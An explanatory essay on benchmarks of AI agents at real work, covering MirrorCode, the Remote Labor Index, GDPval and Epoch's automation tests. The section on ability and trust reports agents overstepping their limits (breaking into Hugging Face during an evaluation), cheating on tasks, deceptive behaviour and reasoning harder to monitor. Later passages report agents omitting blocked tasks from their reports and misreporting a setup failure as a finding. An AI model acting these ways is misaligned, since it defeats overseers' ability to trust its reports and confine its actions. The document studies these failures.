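No model could solve the hardest tasks when Epoch AI and METR released the benchmark in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56 percent. The 19-day run cost $2,600, or about $137 a day. More capable models have come out since, so AI could probably score higher than 56 percent now.

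Models have probably seen some of the original programs in training. Epoch AI checked for memorisation and found that models had rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and had failed to rebuild others that they had memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it doesn't seem to explain the results.

In an Epoch AI podcast, Tom Adamczewski, who built MirrorCode, says its exact specification helps explain models' success rates on it. A model can always measure roughly how much progress it has made, and it can keep working for many times the length of its context window. Models could rebuild a formatted-text converter whose original code has about 16,000 lines. Adamczewski guesses that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to do the same, but calls the guess extremely speculative.

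MirrorCode therefore tests whether a model can keep working and fix its errors over a long period. It gives the model a goal, a way to measure progress and a definite end, and the model never has to ask anyone a question. Few employers can provide a specification that exact. A building firm, for example, could not describe its correct tax return in such detail without first working out the return itself.

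Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, gives the model much less guidance. The model runs a simulated vending machine business. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. Its score is the value of the business at the end. Every step is easy, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens.

In the original experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. A model would misread a delivery date or forget an order, draw a wrong conclusion about what had happened, and keep acting on it. Few of these runs recovered. The collapses didn't coincide with the context window filling up, so Andon Labs doubted that limited memory was the cause.

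Those models are very old by the standards of late 2026, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. Their failures still show how wrong it can be to assume that steps are independent. One misreading made all the later steps worse, and the models lacked the ability that leads a shopkeeper to call the supplier before deciding that a delivery has vanished.

### Whether a scaffold is enough

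Soon after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, a researcher with a background in modelling human cognition argued that agency is easy to add. On this view, a model that answers questions well needs only a program that repeatedly prompts it to act as an agent, pursue a given goal and use certain tools, so there is little real difference between a good adviser and an effective agent. Memory is harder to add, but a capable model should be able to do long tasks once it has some way to remember what it has done.

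The researcher also rejected the idea that long tasks require extremely reliable steps, because people aren't that reliable either. They check their work often, correct it, and learn better strategies as they go. In the formula, a high r can make up for a modest p. A model that can recognise a mistake in someone else's work should be able to find its own if the scaffold makes it check.

A critic replied that turning a promising prototype into something that works in practice often takes years, as it has with self-driving cars. The researcher partly agreed, and thought an agent that could learn anything might still need up to three years before it did substantial work.

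Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* makes the opposite case. In early 2025, its author discussed the question with people from AI companies, universities and start-ups, and listed what models seemed to lack. The list includes memory, judgement (such as setting priorities) and "metacognition", which covers noticing that one is stuck, knowing what one doesn't know and changing the plan when circumstances change.

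One example is planning a child's summer. Besides comparing dates and prices, the planner has to decide whom to ask and what to ask, when to send a reminder, and which assumptions to verify before paying a deposit. Similarly, a support specialist at a software company has to know when to pass a problem on, to whom, and exactly what help to request. A loop that prompts the model to continue provides none of this information.

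Second Thoughts opens with a joke that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the hypothesis. A mathematician had objected in the comments that such a proof would require judgement, planning and insight, at least from a human. The objection is fair, and suggests that models have more of these abilities than the list implied. But a mathematician working on a famous problem knows the goal and can tell a valid proof from an invalid one, whereas someone planning the child's summer has no such clear goal or way to check the plan.

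MirrorCode strongly supports the argument that a scaffold is enough for persistence. Its scaffold is little more than the loop the researcher described, and models have used it to work for days. Part of this success comes from developers training newer models heavily on this kind of work, but nobody had to invent a separate mechanism for pursuing goals.

The results of METR's open-ended tasks count against the argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers judged whether the result was worth using. There is no specification for a good evaluation, and a model can't run a test to check whether its design is good. None of the designs was clearly good enough. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

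But models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated evaluation designs by models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar", and those by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The designs improved while developers were concentrating on programming, which suggests that judgement isn't wholly separate from what makes models good at programming. Judgement may grow with general ability, but more slowly, because developers find it hard to train what they can't check. A scaffold can keep a model working, but whether the work is worth doing depends on the model. METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

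### Ability and trust

An employer also has to be able to leave the agent unsupervised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents showed plenty of agency by keeping at a goal, choosing their own steps and coordinating with one another, but they disregarded the limits of the assignment.

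OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. On computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, the rate of such behaviour fell from 22.0 percent for Sol to 2.4 percent for Astra. But in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's.

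Cheating can make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tried to measure its time horizon in June. Metavert reports that the result was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. An employer who saw only the finished work would count the cheating as success.

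Astra's good results did not carry over to its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October but shelved. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A new version of a model therefore needs a new assessment, even if it has the same name and better scores, whereas a bookkeeper who has handled a firm's money honestly for five years will almost certainly be the same person next month.

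OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Its launch announcement says both models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

That fault can waste a lot of an employer's time. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and something blocks 10 of them. If it reports all 10, the manager can deal with those and leave the other 90 alone, provided the agent is otherwise reliable. If it reports only 8, the manager has to check the 92 tasks that look finished to find the 2 that aren't. A less capable agent that is blocked on 20 tasks but reports all of them might well need less supervision.

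OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Managers do something similar when they tell a new employee to list whatever they couldn't finish. Such an instruction works well, but only for a fault that someone has already noticed.

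## Tests built from paid work: what they show and what they still omit

An exam would hardly have revealed that fault, because nothing blocks a candidate's way and nobody relies on the candidate to say what is unfinished. Some people who build AI tests conclude from cases like this that the gap between scores and employment comes mostly from poor measurement, and that better tests can close it. Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), for example, describes a benchmark whose builders argue that agents do well on benchmarks but disappoint in practice because developers keep scoring them on tasks that don't resemble work.

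Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, also blame training aimed at the tests and easy grading. They add that benchmark makers often want to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with people.

All of this is plausible, but "closing the gap" can mean two things. Tests built from paid work should produce high scores if models were already good enough for most jobs and the old tests failed to show it, and low scores if models were not good enough and the old tests obscured that. The scores would become more accurate in both cases, but only the first would mean that firms were wrong not to use the models.

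So far the results mostly fit the second case. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, completes about a fifth of the projects in a test built from freelance work. But scores on the freelance test have risen extremely fast, and the test itself may be part of the reason. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) calls benchmarks a primary driver of agent development because they influence which tasks developers train on. A good test of work may therefore help developers produce models that can do that work.

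### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as product design, architecture, animation and audio. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it to measure how often an AI agent can do such a project well enough for a paying client, according to the centre's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The projects come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. According to Brand and Burnham, each freelancer had worked at least 2,000 hours there and earned at least $23,000. The average project took 29 hours and cost the client $600. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations of their features, a project that took 60 hours. Another wanted "Singing in the Rain" arranged for a particular list of instruments.

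The agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would consider it at least as good. In the original study, three people judged each project. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

Work that comes close to acceptable earns no credit. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic images of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone changed to a marquise cut. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did this much better than earlier models, but it made the prongs that hold the stone crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety writes that a client would not have accepted the ring as finished work, so it earns no more credit than an empty folder would.

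The best results have risen as follows:

| Date | Model | Automation rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5 | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which also gives about 21 percent for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With 240 projects, luck could move a rate of 41 percent by about 6 points in either direction, which is too little to explain why Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as Astra or why scores have risen since 2025.

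Better test conditions explain some of that rise. In the first round, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor if they needed one. A second agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tended to overrate their own work.

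Extra time and software alone seem to have raised scores little, since Claude Opus 4.5 already had more of both when it scored only 4 percent. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 percent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 percent. Both had the same desktop, time limit and kind of critic, and each used its own developer's scaffold. So the choice of model mattered a lot, though Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for GPT-5.5.

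If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each project it completed to a professional standard would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), more than the $600 that clients paid on average. The true figure is lower because most projects finished below the limit, but someone would also have had to identify the 16 percent that met the standard. With Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3 percent and the same limit, the cost would be about $360.

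### Why the projects failed

At launch, the agents' few successes were mostly sound effects, logos and other images, along with some reports and data work. Scale AI concludes that agents were good at creating something new from a simple prompt but bad at complicated editing and at following a precise brief with many steps. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, 45.6 percent of the failures in that first round involved work below a professional standard, and 35.7 percent involved incomplete or malformed deliverables.

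Lack of memory explains little of these failures, since the agent had the whole brief available. An incomplete deliverable suggests weak agency, because a freelancer would check the files against the brief before sending them. Poor quality could have several causes, including poor vision, clumsy use of design software and not knowing what good work looks like.

Some failures in July were harder to see. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem until a builder tried to work from the model.

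On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a project had taken the freelancer, so length didn't explain the failures either. METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI works well for programming but didn't hold for these projects. Models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which may take a professional little time, but in minutes they finished some digital art that would take a person hours. So we can't assume that a model that can handle a week of programming can also handle an afternoon of audio work.

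### Grading by machine

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both versions of a project in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted its strictness on four earlier systems until it passed about as many projects as the human evaluators did, 3.3 percent. Then they tried it on two new models:

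| Model | Passed by people (%) | Passed by the AI judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 17.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 18.8 |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it overrated their work, so an employer who relied on it would expect two or three times as much usable work as the models deliver.

This happens because judging a project takes much the same skills as doing it. To notice that the bathroom picture was a fake, the judge had to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, and current agents are clumsy with such software. Newer models' failures also look better. If a developer used a judge like this to train a model, the model could learn to make work that passes a quick look.

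### GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

Three other tests cover more kinds of office work, with shorter tasks. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. People in these occupations do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a price list while complying with World Health Organization standards. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

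Experts compare the AI's work with a person's, as in the Remote Labor Index, but they can also call a tie. The record of 74 percent from February 2026 combined 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties. In 2025 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*).

Brand and Burnham attributed the gap between models' results on GDPval and their 4 percent on the Remote Labor Index to the index's longer projects and to models' weakness with images, sound and video. The later finding that project length made no difference within the index mainly supports the second explanation. GDPval tasks usually end in an Office file, which models make more easily than an animation. GDPval also uses tasks that experts devised for the test, whereas the index uses freelance projects that clients had commissioned.

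Some GDPval tasks have also become easier with time. More than half the tasks depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5 percent are set at a date that has passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, written as if that period were still ahead, but a model tested now can look up what happened.

APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each takes an expert about two hours, and the agent has to find the relevant material in a cluttered set of files. In one task, it must decide whether data exposed in a breach count as personal data under European law, using folders that also contain another client's papers and privacy laws from outside Europe. An AI grades the answers against a list of facts, which is reasonable for such questions.

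Mercor's experts used language models to make the tasks harder, so February's best score of 30 percent is probably lower than the success rate on ordinary work in these professions. The scaffold may also have lowered scores, because it gave models 79 tools, many of which repackaged programming tools they could already use.

Agents' Last Exam accepts new tasks from the public so it can grow as agents improve. Clauday reports that in June 2026 the best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in Codex, passed 26.2 percent of the tasks. For the hardest tier, Clauday gives a pass rate of 2.6 percent. On the Remote Labor Index, the best rate more than doubled between July and November, so the June figures are a poor guide to December's models.

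Agents' Last Exam may be right that older benchmarks measured the wrong things. On the paper's own test, which is meant to resemble work, the best agent failed about three in four tasks. This result is evidence that agents lack some of the abilities they need, as well as evidence that older benchmarks measured ability badly.

### What a pass certifies

A model can also pass a test of work without doing the whole job correctly. Hua and colleagues distinguish between the product a task requires and the part of it that is graded, using APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software work, as an example.

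In one task, the agent has to write a script that uploads a file of user records to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues wrote three scripts that altered the data, and all three passed. One extra line of test code caught them. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, an agent could similarly change or invent data and still pass every test.

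They call this an evaluation gap, because the task requires something that the grading doesn't assess, and the test's makers can fix it. The other kind of omission is a scope boundary. A GDPval task may require a document for a grant programme but not the signature and filing that would follow in an office. The score is still valid for the document, but it doesn't show that the model can manage grants.

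Better measurement helps most with evaluation gaps. If Henley's records had been in that file, the bookkeeper would soon have heard about the invented ones. Scope boundaries are harder to remove because every extra step involves another person or system that the test has to simulate.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI avoided much of that imitation by testing AI on its own office's work. When one of its researchers tried AI on tasks from his own job earlier in 2026, the AI failed every one. Epoch AI argued then that organisations should run such tests more often, because benchmarks kept showing the same limitations. It has since turned the experiment into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports.

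Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

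Epoch graded the results against a list of criteria that set out the standard it expects of its own staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met an average of 65 percent of the criteria. Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

The models did best on coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, and worst where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart so crowded that readers would have missed the point. An Epoch designer made a simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

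In November Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the criteria and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's general index. *The Epoch Brief* for November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 there. The index therefore did not reflect a 17-point difference on actual work. That difference should be treated with some caution, because two or three tasks could produce it in a set as small as October's 11. But it agrees with the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5.2 also did far better than the original GPT-6 Astra.

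Epoch's test is harsher than a job in one way, because the models must meet every criterion at the first attempt without asking a question. A manager often sends back a new employee's first draft, and nobody has reported how many new employees would pass under the same conditions. If few would, the models are closer to an ordinary beginner than their failures suggest. The difference would then appear in later drafts, when the beginner has learned what the manager wants. The November results suggest that models may revise poorly, because they tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better work by people.

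### Partial credit and acceptance

A model can meet 65 percent of the criteria without finishing a single task. Suppose two models each attempt 20 tasks, and each task has 20 criteria. Model A meets 13 criteria on every task. Model B meets all 20 on 13 tasks and none on the other seven. Both score 65 percent, but Model A has delivered nothing that a firm can use as it stands, while Model B has delivered 13 finished pieces of work and seven obvious failures.

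Meeting 65 percent of the criteria also doesn't mean doing 65 percent of the work. Suppose a research report takes ten hours, and the 13 easiest of its 20 criteria, such as a clear title, working links and correct labels, take two of those hours. A model that meets only those 13 saves at most two hours. Hong and colleagues warn that their own scores may partly reflect easy criteria.

Criteria also depend on one another, as one of the October tasks shows. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce (their token budget) too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

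To estimate the damage from such a mistake, suppose the tested models would have answered 80 percent of the questions correctly with enough room to answer. If 22 percent of the runs, chosen at random, come back empty and count as wrong, the measured result is 62 percent (0.78 × 0.80). The work can still earn credit for code that runs, correctly labeled charts and well-written text. But the report would mislead anyone who acted on it, and someone would have to repeat the experiment. A careful researcher who saw a fifth of the answers missing would have suspected the setup first.

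By contrast, when a model goes from meeting 95 percent of a task's criteria to meeting all of them, the average barely moves, but the firm can stop doing that task by hand. This has happened once at Epoch. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Keeping the task in the test with full marks would have raised the average only from 65 percent to about 68.

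Removing tasks that AI can do also makes the test harder as models improve. The score might therefore stay at 65 percent for years while the firm hands over half its work to AI. The number of tasks handed over is the better measure for an employer.

An acceptance rate, such as the one used by the Remote Labor Index, avoids these problems but can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the quality of a model's work varies across projects along a bell curve, and 2.5 percent of projects meet the client's standard. If average quality then rises by one standard deviation at a time, the share that passes goes from 2.5 percent to 17, 52, 85 and 98 percent. The actual rates of 2.5, 15.8 and 41.3 percent resemble the early part of this series, so steady improvement could explain them. The last few percent may come more slowly than the middle.

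### Which work the tests cover

A firm that trusted these scores would still need to know whether they cover its kind of work. Wang and colleagues examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and used a language model to map a large sample of the tasks onto O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The model's mappings matched those of two human annotators in about 90 percent of the cases the annotators checked.

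The occupations fall into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. GDPval touched 11 of these (47.8 percent), and all the benchmarks together touched 13 (56.5 percent). The ten missing families include some made up mostly of physical work, so not every gap is a failure of the test makers. Coverage was higher for activities that recur across jobs, such as getting information or analysing data. GDPval covered 58.5 percent of these activities, and the whole set covered 85.4 percent.

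These percentages are generous, since a single task is enough for a family to count as covered. The distribution of tasks is much more lopsided:

| Job family | Share of its work that is digital (%) | Share of benchmark tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88 | 1.4 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71 | 0.7 |
| Legal | 70 | 0.3 |

Most of the tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6 percent of US workers. Wang and colleagues think this is because programming tasks are easy to describe and a computer can check the results. Managers also work mainly on computers, but their goals are often vague, and it may take months to learn whether a decision was right.

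The same pattern appears in the skills that benchmarks test. Many tasks test getting information and working with computers, which the audit estimates make up 3.1 and 2.4 percent, respectively, of what US workers do. Very few test dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. So a bookkeeper's work counts as covered if some benchmark has a model prepare accounts, even if no task requires it to call a client about a late payment.

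Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that it is a mistake to choose a test's fields by their share of the economy or from O*NET, as they say GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. They argue that many tasks still don't justify the price of the best models, so a test should concentrate on the fields where those models will matter most. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and AI research, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

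That is a sensible way to follow the best models, but it doesn't show how much they reduce the need for workers overall. A model could transform drug discovery while most offices still needed as many people as before. GDPx also ranks the models differently from Epoch's tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx despite being weak at software engineering, while Fable 5.2 was well ahead on Epoch's tasks. An employer therefore can't assume that the top model on one work benchmark will be the best for its own firm.

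### What full marks on work benchmarks would leave out

A model that scored 100 percent on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents could do a very wide range of valuable tasks, and some people's jobs closely resemble the tests. An illustrator whose clients send a full brief, accept the first good version and never come back could lose most of that work to the model.

In all three tests, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions and returns one set of files. Brand and Burnham point out that people normally go back and forth with a client to find out what the client wants, settle the details and respond to comments. For the Remote Labor Index, reviewers checked that every project's instructions and materials were complete. Complete instructions are fair to the agent, which has nobody to ask, but they remove a large part of the work. An agent that replied to an unclear brief with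 the right question would fail, because it had delivered no files.

The index also doesn't test whether a model can tell when a job isn't worth doing, which is part of a professional's judgement. Every project in it has a finished version by a professional, because the grading depends on one, so the test can't include a project that a good freelancer would have turned down or that the client should have cancelled halfway through. A model without this judgement could still get full marks.

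Long-term memory hardly counts in the index, as on most benchmarks, because no project refers to an earlier one. The tasks in GDPval and APEX-Agents are also detached from any wider business, with its policies, habits and plans. APEX-Agents makes the model search through many files, but somebody else put them there. The model therefore lacks what an employee learns over several years, such as why a folder was left half-finished or which of two spreadsheets the boss trusts.

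Epoch's tasks come closer, because they are real work in a real organisation and the models get the background information a new employee would get. But the models started the November round with no experience of the job, just as they had in October, while a person hired in October would have had a month of corrections to learn from.

The tests cover sustained agency better than memory. An agent that works for up to 24 hours on an animation has to plan the steps, keep the brief in mind and fix what goes wrong. But it never has to decide which of several projects comes first, follow up with a client who has stopped answering, or warn a manager that a deadline will slip.

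Most jobs also include work away from a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI in a limited sense as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, but adds that it excludes most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. He also finds that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations and have become harder to describe, so they will be harder to turn into test questions.

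Brand and Burnham expect that if models reached very high scores, people would spend less time producing documents and designs and more time planning, delegating and checking, as many programmers already do. A firm might still need fewer people if one person could direct the work that five used to do.

Test makers could add some of what is missing by leaving details out of the brief and providing a client who answers questions, or by linking 50 projects so that the tenth depends on a remark in the second. But each addition would make the test slower and the grading more expensive, and people would have to do much of the grading as long as AI judges overrate good-looking work. Like a probationary period, a test with all these additions would take months and need an employer's attention throughout, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time it ended.
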